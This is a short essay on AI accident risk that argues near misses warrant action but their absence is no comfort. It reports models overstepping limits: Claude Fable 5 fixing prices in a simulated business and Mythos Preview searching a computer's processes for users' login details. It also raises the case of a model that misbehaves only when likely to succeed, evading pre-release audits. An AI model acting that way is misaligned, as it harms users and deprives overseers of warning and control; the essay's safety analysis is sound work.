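A small chance of catastrophe adds up over many new kinds of accident. Suppose 1 in 100 new kinds of AI accident is catastrophic on its first occurrence. Over 20 new kinds, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. A company that learned perfectly from each accident would prevent repeats but would not lower this figure.

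However, large accidents often have smaller predecessors. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's processes for users' login details. Both were harmless enough to study without urgency. For every such near miss, a company can work out what the same behaviour would do with more access, more skill or a million more users.

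Yet Anthropic had these examples, and its pre-release audits still did not reveal misalignment this severe. Some disasters have no small version, and a model that misbehaved only when it was likely to succeed would give no warning either.

Companies should therefore act sooner when near misses occur, but they shouldn't relax just because there haven't been any. Where a first accident could be catastrophic, limits on access, independent layers of protection and a wide safety margin have to be in place before release. If a company can't show that these would hold against a danger it has not thought of, it should delay the release or give the model less power.
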